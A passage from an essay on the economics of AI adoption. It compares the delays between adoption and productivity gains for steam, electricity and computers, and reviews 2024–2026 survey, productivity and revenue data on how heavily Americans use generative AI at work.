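Citadel Securities, an American trading firm, raised the main objection to the third camp in February 2026 in a note by Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight was responding to a scenario by Citrini Research and Alap Shah in which, as Fortune (2026) summarises it, AI displaces so many office workers that American unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. He argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". AI may help to build better AI, but firms still have to pay for integration and satisfy regulators, and late adopters gain less than early ones. He therefore expects adoption to follow the usual S-shaped curve.

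This is an investor's view, and it doesn't estimate how long integration takes. It is a good argument against inferring rapid spread from self-improvement alone. But the third camp claims that AI can reduce the cost of integration, and Citadel Securities takes that cost as given without considering whether AI could do the work.

Flight's argument about computing power is harder to answer. If firms automate quickly, they will bid up the price of computing power and keep human workers wherever AI costs more than they do. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Flight (2026) adds that the computing power a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. Expensive computing would probably limit AI that does the daily work of staff more than AI that helps install a system once. Firms would then be able to install AI systems more cheaply but not afford to run them at full scale.

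Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post replying to the Citadel note, accepts that established firms adopt slowly but doubts that their slowness will protect them. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, so an industry can change even if most of its existing firms do not. Statistics on workers could miss this change. If firms that rely heavily on AI employed 5% of an industry's workers but made 30% of its sales, a survey of workers would find very little heavy use of AI.

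The post offers no data on how often this happens. Its example is the writer Aella, who used Claude to produce charts that the post calls better than anything from New Zealand's national statistics agency. But the agency can't lose its place to a competitor as a shop can, and somebody still has to collect the data. Displacement should be fastest where anyone can start a business and customers can switch easily, as with many kinds of software. A new hospital or bank needs licences, capital and public trust before it can take business from an existing one.

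Established firms can also buy the same AI. Narayanan asked Cotra how an AI that was good at running companies could give any of them an edge if all of them had it. Cotra replied that companies might then have to use it, and that human chief executives might keep their titles while AI made the decisions. Narayanan agreed that the economy was heading that way, but expected the change to take decades. Competition puts pressure on slow firms, but how soon they have to respond depends on how long loyal customers, long contracts and licences protect them.

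## Whether the delay between adoption and productivity gains has also shortened

Competition may push firms to adopt AI quickly, but the extrapolators' argument also requires the impact lag to have shrunk, while Narayanan and Kapoor's requires it to have stayed long. Economic historians have estimated when steam, electricity and computers each began to raise national productivity, which gives three impact lags to compare.

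### Steam and the method for dating its effect

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, dated steam's effect on Britain with growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam contributed to this growth both because workers got more steam power and because steam power got cheaper.

Crafts measured the first by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by steam engines' share of national income. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income, so extra steam power added about 0.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Crafts measured the second by calculating how much the economy saved as steam power became cheaper. A horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, at constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use by 1910,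 this saved about 1.8% of GDP, or 0.05 percentage points a year over forty years.

The same sums for each period, with railways included, give steam's total contribution to British productivity growth.

| Period | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and Crafts estimates that steam's major impact came about 80 years later. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak of steam's impact about a hundred years after Watt's patent. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add 57 years to either figure.

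Much of this delay came from the time it took to make steam engines more efficient. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do work that took Watt's engine 12.5 pounds and a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine 5. Water power stayed cheaper for many users, and steam did not match it in total horsepower until 1830. Railways then supplied most of steam's contribution until 1870, so the productivity gains depended on a further invention as well as on better engines.

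### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. But electricity did little to raise productivity in American manufacturing until after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that the sector's total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. That gives an impact lag of about 40 years.

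In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) uses the accounts of engineers and factory owners to explain the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran under the ceiling for the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was working. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

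The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Other factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so saving a quarter of it cut total costs by less than 1%.

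The large gains came from putting a small motor on every machine, a system called unit drive. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work was done, and cranes could carry materials through the space that belts had filled. Workers had better light, machines ran at steadier speeds, and a broken motor stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

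Engineers therefore knew about the gains some twenty years before the productivity surge. Other things held unit drive back:

- Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to individual motors.
- Separate motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the same group of machines, because each had to cope with its own machine's maximum load.
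- Cheap power from large utilities became widely available only in the 1910s.
- Few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. One shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven shafts until 1962.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

Electricity explains only part of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had strong reasons to reorganise work and keep experienced staff, whatever powered their machines. A study that compared industries by how far they had adopted unit drive attributed 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth to unit drive, a little under half of the total.

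Britain's experience suggests that quick adoption doesn't always bring quick productivity gains. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had roughly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Yet their productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to only 1.9% in 1924–37, below the American rate. David and Wright suggest that American growth was faster because managers there had more experience of high wages and high schools supplied more of the workers the new factories needed. Britain had also lost export markets, which complicates the comparison.

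### Computers and Solow's paradox

Businesses began buying computers in the early 1950s, but in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% from 1966 to 1989.

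David's *Computer and Dynamo* had already compared computers with electric power. It argued that an observer in 1900 could have said that dynamos (electric generators) were everywhere except in the economic statistics. On this view, computers had not failed but were still spreading. In 1979 they supplied about half a percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, and by 1990 still only 13.8%. That share grew almost exactly as fast as small motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914.

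Heavy use of computers may have arrived no faster than heavy use of motors did, even though adoption lags had been falling throughout. David and Wright warn that such similarities in timing may be coincidence.

Firms also repeated the mistake of early adopters of electricity by fitting computers into their old systems. David describes offices that used personal computers as little more than terminals for the existing mainframe. Writing a letter now involved style sheets, file servers and backups, which could easily use up the time saved on typing.

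In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) doubts that there was much of a paradox and concludes that economists had expected too much too soon. Crafts estimates that information and communications technology (ICT) added 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to British growth in any period. ICT could not have added much more because it was still a small part of the economy. A technology that earns 0.5% of national income adds only 0.1 points a year to growth, even if its stock grows by 20% annually.

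The comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of computers. The 0.69 points include software and telecommunications equipment, and fall to 0.46 without them. American statisticians also adjusted computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines, and Crafts thinks this may add nearly 0.2 points. David objects that the small size of computer investment doesn't explain why the rest of productivity growth collapsed. Crafts and David may both be right, since computers could have added to growth while something unrelated reduced it by more.

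Growth in American output per hour did eventually pick up, from about 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. Information technology's contribution to that growth rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points over the same years, enough to account for the whole acceleration. But about two fifths of that increase came from greater efficiency in making computers and chips, which didn't depend on other firms reorganising. Some of the rest may have come from a temporary boom.

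The impact lag for computers is therefore about 44 years if counted from the first commercial machines in 1951 to 1995, or 24 years if counted from the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. By Crafts's estimate, the effect was already substantial in the 1970s and 1980s, which would make both figures too long.

### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how productivity is measured. A firm that redesigns its work around a new technology spends heavily on planning, training and trial runs. This spending has lasting value, but accountants mostly treat it as a running cost, unlike the purchase of a machine. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity therefore dips at first and later climbs, in a J shape.

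Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For three years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work instead. Each year a worker spends on the redesign permanently adds 0.2 units to the firm's annual output, starting the following year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if redesign counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
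| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 92 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 10 | 94 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 106 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone is working as well as before. In year 4 it jumps by 13%, but the real improvement that year is only 2%. Total factor productivity is distorted even more. The six extra units in year 4 are the return on an investment of 30 worker-years, just as if the firm had bought a machine. Counting that investment as both output and capital would show no change in efficiency in any year. The official measure counts it as neither, so it first understates efficiency and then overstates it.

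The distortion may be large across an economy. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) cites the three economists' estimate that, once this hidden investment is included, American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Firms that use AI also show some evidence of the pattern. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Census Bureau data on early industrial AI show disruption to production followed by medium-term improvement at most firms.

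Extrapolators can use the J-curve to explain weak productivity figures as the result of heavy investment in a useful technology, but heavy investment in a useless one would also produce them. If the redesign in the example had failed, the firm would have made 90 units in each of the three years instead of 90, 92 and 94, a difference that would be hard to spot in national statistics. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that investors may be paying for the upswing before the economy has been through the dip, so high share prices don't show whether the technology is useful.

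Better measurement also does not bring the benefits to everyone else any sooner. The firm's customers have fewer goods to buy until year 4, no matter how the accountants record the redesign.

### Extending three impact lags to AI

The lags of 80, 40 and 24 years appear to decline steadily. Fitting a constant percentage decline to them, as Fink and colleagues did with adoption lags, gives an impact lag of about 18 years for a technology dating from 2022. AI's effect on productivity would then become visible around 2040.

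The answer depends heavily on two choices: when computers began, and what counts as a visible effect. The table below tries two options for each. In the upper rows the effect is visible when historians usually say it was. In the lower rows it is visible in the first period for which the technology's estimated contribution reached 0.2 points a year, dated from the middle of that period. (For electricity, Crafts's figures imply about 0.35 points for 1899–1919.)

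| Visible effect | Computers start in | Steam | Electricity | Computers | AI | AI's effect visible by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dates | 1971 | 80 | 40 | 24 | 18 | 2040 |
| Usual dates | 1951 | 80 | 40 | 44 | 30 | 2052 |
| 0.2 points a year | 1971 | 71 | 27 | 11 | 7 | 2029 |
| 0.2 points a year | 1951 | 71 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 2040 |

Equally defensible choices put the date of AI's productivity gains between 2029 and 2052. If we date computers from 1951, the lag did not fall between electricity and computers, so the whole decline happened between steam and electricity.

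Even these ranges understate the method's uncertainty, because three points are barely enough to estimate the error of a fitted line. For the second row, the standard 95% prediction interval runs from about six weeks to about seven thousand years. The first row's interval is much narrower, 13 to 24 years, but only because its three points happen to lie almost exactly on a line.

More precise dates would not fix this, because the three delays had different causes. The gains from steam depended on better boilers, those from electricity on new factories and power grids, and those from computers on cheaper chips. The delay for AI, whatever its cause, may not follow a trend drawn through these three. The steam case is probably the least relevant, since AI models have improved far faster than steam engines did. All three technologies, like those in the adoption-lag data, also succeeded. David and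 Wright, who did much to popularise the comparison between computers and electricity, say that it cannot be used to predict the future path of computing, which depends on business and policy decisions not yet made.

In all three cases, productivity rose at about the time that use became heavy, and this pattern is more useful than the trend. Steam's contribution grew tenfold in the two decades after it caught up with water power, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that began with motors supplying just over half of factory power. Most of the impact lag was therefore the time it took to reach heavy use. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that early uptake is a poor guide to impact. It also means that if AI came into heavy use within a few years, history would give little reason to expect several more decades of delay.

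### Light bulb or dynamo

Economists also disagree about how long any gains from AI would last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised output per hour by making work safer and easier to see, but the direct gains ended once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo kept improving and led to further inventions, such as the redesigned factory, so it raised growth for much longer. The microscope made research more productive.

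Suppose a technology like the light bulb raises output per hour by 5%. If it takes ten years to spread, it adds about half a point a year to growth over that decade and nothing afterwards. If it takes forty years, it adds about an eighth of a point a year, which would be very hard to see in the statistics. A technology like the dynamo might add another 5% through new products and another 5% through reorganisation, with each gain starting before the previous one had ended.

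Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. They used patents, companies' earnings calls and the topics people ask AI about to look for wide use, continuing improvement, knock-on inventions and signs of use in research. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) finds that programmers who use AI try more new libraries (packages of ready-made code) and combine them in ways nobody had before. This is a fairly modest kind of invention, but a technology like the light bulb would not produce it.

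The classification concerns what AI might eventually do, and Baily and colleagues do not commit to how quickly. They warn that economies have taken a long time to absorb past revolutionary technologies. They also note that productivity growth has been modest despite smartphones, cloud computing and earlier forms of machine learning, which also looked promising.

AI's resemblance to the dynamo is, if anything, a reason to expect a longer wait for the largest gains. An office could benefit from a light bulb as soon as it was installed, but a factory had to be rebuilt to get the most out of electric motors. Generative AI could easily bring small gains soon from faster drafting and coding, and larger ones later from reorganised firms. An early rise in productivity would then be little help in predicting when the larger gains would come.

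### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether the lag has shortened by comparing industries. For several technologies, they could date the start of heavy use in each industry and measure how many years passed before that industry's productivity accelerated. The comparison of industries by their use of unit drive is a model for this. This method would provide dozens of observations, so a real decline in the lag should be visible. National case studies would add evidence more slowly, because the economy produces so few general-purpose technologies.

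The most informative data on AI would follow individual firms from the day they began to reorganise, recording their output and their spending on redesign and training. The J-curve implies that productivity dips before it rises, and the dispute is over how long the dip lasts. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* assumes that most costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and that benefits build up over 24 to 42 months. If firms in many industries kept to that timetable, the extrapolators would be right about this stage, regardless of what happened with steam.

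New firms built around AI would provide a further test. If they soon became much more productive than their older rivals, the difficulty of changing existing firms would explain the delay. If they were no more productive after several years, old habits and systems could not explain it, and the limits of the technology or of the surrounding rules would be the more likely cause.

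## What adoption and economic data show for AI so far

With steam, electricity and computers, national productivity rose at about the time each came into heavy use. AI use is widespread but not yet heavy. In the spring of 2026, 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but only about 6% of the hours Americans worked involved using it.

### How many people and firms use AI

The 62% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey that economists run with about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents count as users if they say they use generative AI for their job or outside it, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month would probably count. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day.

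Uptake has risen in every quarter with data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, starts at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. It passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's trend for earlier household technologies implied that reaching 50% would take about 12 years. People who extrapolated from the decline in adoption lags have therefore been right about uptake so far and, if anything, too cautious.

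Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) originally estimated in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, which is the "40% of adults" that Narayanan and others cite. They later changed the order of their questions and revised the 2024 results, so the current series gives 44.6% for the same quarter. Comparing the original figure with today's 62% overstates the growth by about five percentage points.

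Estimates from other surveys range from 16% to nearly 90%, depending on who is surveyed and what is counted. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the polling company Gallup reports its survey of a random sample of employees. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* covers employed people in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Census Bureau surveys businesses. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, uses a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of organisations around the world.

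| Who answered | What counted as use | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 (FRED) | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% | Spring 2026 |
| Employed Americans aged 18–64 (FRED) | Generative AI for work | 45% | Spring 2026 |
| US employees (Gallup) | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| US employees (Gallup) | AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% | August 2026 |
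| US employees (Gallup) | AI at work every day | 16% | August 2026 |
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | AI in the business | About 25% | Reported in December 2026 |
| Staff of organisations worldwide (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

The Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption rose from 5.4% in February 2024 to about 18% at the end of 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). The Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so some of the increase may not be real. Adoption varies widely by industry, and had already reached 60% among computing and web-hosting firms in the spring of 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026).

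45% of workers use AI, but only a quarter of businesses do. One possible reason is that the Census Bureau counts all businesses equally, regardless of size, and large firms use AI more. But Bick and colleagues found in 2024 that differences by firm size were far too small to explain a similar gap. They concluded that people were using AI in firms that had not officially adopted it, much like Alexander's doctors. They also found broadly similar rates of use in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard had surveyed in Denmark, so heavy unofficial use is probably not limited to America. McKinsey's figure is higher partly because about a third of its respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue.

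Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but its ranking of countries puts the United States 24th, at 28.3%. These must be different measures. The 28.3% is about half the Real-Time Population Survey's 2025 result for the United States, which is close to 53%. The lower figure may be useful for ranking countries, but it is a poor guide to how many Americans have started using AI.

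Uptake among firms may be close to levelling off. Between May and July 2026, researchers asked senior executives in seven countries what they expected over the next three years. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI, and firms in most of the countries expected to use generative AI less. If they are right, most further growth must come from heavier use by firms that already have AI.

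### How much of their work people do with AI

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe American use of AI as "widespread but shallow". They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations, then asked which they did and which they regularly used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But most of the people doing a task used AI for it in under 3% of tasks, and that share did not pass 70% for any task.

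According to a summary of the research from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), AI use ranged from 87% among computer research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, although a standard measure of what AI could help with predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors may explain the gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about twice the predicted share.

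Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. This may mean that people find more uses as they learn, in which case use should deepen even if the models don't improve. It may also mean that the most enthusiastic people started first.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe and among European countries. Chatbots reached all of them at about the same time, so availability alone doesn't explain the gaps. Differences in workers and types of firm account for much of the variation. Use is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

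The best single measure of how intensively people use AI at work is the share of work hours that it assists. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, this share rose from 4.1% in the second half of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of employed adults who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%.

The economists estimate the hours from people's answers about how many days a week they use AI and roughly how long they use it on those days. Someone who works 40 hours a week and uses AI on three days, for 15 to 59 minutes each day, uses it for between 45 minutes and almost three hours. That is 1.9% to 7.4% of their working hours. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* takes the midpoint of the two bounds, so the 6.3% is a rough estimate.

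It also covers only the time workers spend using AI, so it misses software that automatically sends invoices to a model overnight. Such use is probably substantial, since Appel and colleagues classified 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface in 2025 as automation, compared with about half of conversations in its chatbot.

### From hours of use to a productivity gain

In 2024 Bick and colleagues turned their estimate of hours into an estimate of economic impact with one multiplication:

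$$\text{gain in labour productivity} = \text{share of work hours assisted} \times \text{gain in each assisted hour}$$

They assumed that AI made people 25% more productive while they used it, the median result of five randomised studies. They estimated that AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, so the overall productivity gain was between 0.125% and 0.875%. The same calculation with the 2026 figure of 6.3% of work hours gives a gain of about 1.6%.

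The economists have since added a more direct question, asking people who used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The savings came to 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) put the 1.4% into a standard model of production and got a productivity gain of 1.1%. Increasing that gain in proportion to the hours saved gives about 1.7% for 2026.

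| | 2024, first estimate | 2024, later estimate | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted | 0.5–3.5% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Productivity gain, at 25% per assisted hour | 0.125–0.875% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Work hours saved | Not asked | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Productivity gain, from hours saved | Not estimated | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The later estimate of the share of hours AI assisted in 2024 is about twice the midpoint of the original range of 0.5% to 3.5%. About half of the apparent rise from that midpoint to 6.3% is therefore due to better measurement. Many sceptics still quote the original range, which was too low even for 2024.

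The two methods agree well, but this is only mildly reassuring because both use answers from the same people. The result also depends heavily on the gain per assisted hour. Studies in the Stanford HAI report found gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 50% in marketing output. Applying these to all assisted hours gives an overall productivity gain of 0.9% to 3.2%.

These are total gains since AI arrived. Per year, the calculation implies that AI added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth between 2024 and 2026. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.38 points a year in Britain in its best two decades. So if people turned all the time they saved into output, AI would be contributing about as much each year as steam did at its peak, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

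The time workers save with AI may not have raised measured productivity. The St. Louis Fed points out that someone who finishes early without telling the boss can take a longer break, which is good for the worker but doesn't increase output. The experiments behind the 25% figure may also have picked tasks that suit AI. And finishing one task sooner helps little if the next step takes as long as before.

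### Why faster coding has produced few extra releases

Software is a good place to check whether saved time becomes output, because programmers use AI heavily and record nearly all their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who started using AI with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that programmers direct interactively and 180% with agents that work on their own.

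Much of this increase did not reach users. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reports that the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In app stores, the researchers found more new apps but no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

The researchers explain this by human bottlenecks, since someone still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does very little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the number of releases, $Y$, depends equally on coding, $C$, and on human work such as design and review, $H$:

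$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent is −3 because (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If coding $C$ and human work $H$ both start at 1, so do releases $Y$. A 180% increase in coding raises $C$ to 2.8, but releases rise by only 24%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by 26%. If AI sped up the human work by 180% as well, releases would also rise by 180%.

This is a small example of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside delays, and it comes from the industry where adoption is easiest. Better coding agents would add almost nothing here, but agents that could take over review and testing, which the third camp is counting on, would make a great difference.

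*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found larger gains at a stage closer to finished work. It follows 802 developers at a company that told them to double their output with AI. In early 2025, before the order, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews). By April 2026 the average was 44.3. Developers who were active throughout made slightly larger gains, so hiring does not explain the increase. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

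But the researchers attribute only part of the doubling to AI. The order gave developers a reason to work harder, or to split one large change into two small ones. More pull requests also don't necessarily lead to more products that people use, as the GitHub data suggest.

### Profits, executives and jobs

AI's effect on company profits does not seem to be spreading. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as in 2025. Over the same year, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

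Tinkoff and colleagues also report that the share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant stayed at about 6%. This suggests that the flat 37% does not mask growing gains at the firms that already had some. Profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. AI also costs money, and about a fifth of respondents said the expense had limited their use of it.

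Individuals are much more positive, with 80% in the same survey saying AI had made them personally more productive. By contrast, Trendflows' *The 50% Milestone No One Is Celebrating* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which 89% saw no change in productivity from AI over the past three years. Capable agents did not exist for much of that period.

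Both groups could be right. The 2.2% of hours that AI saves comes to about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. A firm with 100 employees would gain more than two people's worth of time, but in small pieces across the whole staff, so no job becomes unnecessary and an executive might see no change in sales or payroll. To get more from those minutes, managers would have to rearrange who does what.

Few organisations that have introduced AI appear to have transformed how they work. In May 2026, Gallup surveyed employees of such organisations and found that 65% thought AI had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most say that AI has not changed how much they collaborate.

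Executives mostly expect the benefits of AI to come later. CIO Dive reports that about 95% of discussions of AI and productivity on earnings calls concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of discussions of productivity without AI. Their forecasts about jobs, at least, have been unreliable. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents to its 2025 survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later 14% reported a reduction.

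The effects may be larger among young workers. Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, without large losses in overall employment. This is consistent with firms cutting back on hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff, but a fall in one occupation could have other causes, such as weaker demand for software.

### Official US productivity figures

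American productivity has grown faster since ChatGPT's release, though the cause is unclear. Economists at the St. Louis Fed calculated that output per hour grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to mid-2025. The faster growth added a total of 1.89 percentage points over that later period.

The same team used workers' reports of time saved in early 2025 to estimate that AI had raised productivity by 1.3% since ChatGPT's release, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. In principle, AI could account for about two thirds of the acceleration, but only if workers turned all the time they saved into output. The economists also stress that the link between AI and productivity in their data is only a correlation. The recovery from the pandemic disrupted productivity in the same years, and using a baseline other than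 2015–2019 would change the size of the acceleration.

An effect this small is also hard to detect in national statistics. Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to AI, productivity growth in any year typically differs from its long-run average by about one percentage point. The average over $n$ years then has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ points. If AI added 0.35 points a year, the gain would reach twice the standard error only after $(2/0.35)^2$, or about 33 years. A gain of 1.5 points a year would take about two years.

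A very large effect from AI would show up in the official figures fairly soon, but the figures cannot distinguish an effect the size of steam's from no effect. They show no clear sign of AI so far, which is decent evidence against the most dramatic forecasts for the years up to 2025 and very weak evidence against anything else.

### What customers pay for AI

Revenue is the strongest sign that customers find AI valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, by Todd's count. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's securities filing. Its quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed to 47%, which is still far faster than almost any large company's.

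This revenue is consistent with the productivity calculation. The American economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so a 1.6% gain would be worth roughly $500 billion. The two companies' revenue is about a fifth of that, and some of it comes from consumers and other countries. If the gain were real, customers would be paying much less than AI was worth to them, as they do for most useful things. But the revenue doesn't prove the gain, because firms can spend heavily on something they only hope will pay off, as the earnings calls suggest.

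In surveys, the share of work hours that AI assists grew by about half in under two years, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in one. Anthropic's revenue may have grown faster partly because it took customers from rivals or gained more abroad. Agents probably explain some of the difference too, because a programmer running several agents at once uses far more computing power per hour than one asking a chatbot questions. If so, assisted hours increasingly understate how much work AI does.

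Productivity figures miss some of AI's value. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning what it is worth to users beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. Most users pay little or nothing, and GDP largely leaves out benefits that nobody pays for.

### Why the current data fit all three positions

Each of the three camps can explain these figures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to try AI quickly, use it for a small part of their work and change their organisations slowly, which describes America in 2026 well. Extrapolators expected the rapid uptake and can attribute the flat profits to the early part of a J-curve. The third camp can argue that agents able to do much of the reorganising have only recently arrived, so data from weaker systems are irrelevant.

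The J-curve explanation depends on firms spending heavily on reorganisation now, and there is limited evidence that they are. In August 2026, only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. Five large technology companies were on course to invest more than $650 billion in 2026 (The Next Web, *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, 2026), but much of this goes on data centres, whose buildings and computers statisticians already count as investment. The J-curve concerns spending that they miss, such as training and redesign. Shallow use is therefore a better explanation of today's small effects than hidden investment. If there is a J-curve dip in measured productivity, it may still be ahead.

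### Readings that would separate them

The share of work hours that AI assists is probably the most useful series to watch, although it will take a few years to be informative. It rose by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2024 and 2026, or about 28% a year. The table projects the share forward at each of these rates.

| Growth in assisted hours | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
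| 1.3 points a year | 6.3% | 8.8% | 11% | 2061 |
| 28% a year | 6.3% | 10.3% | 17% | 2034 |

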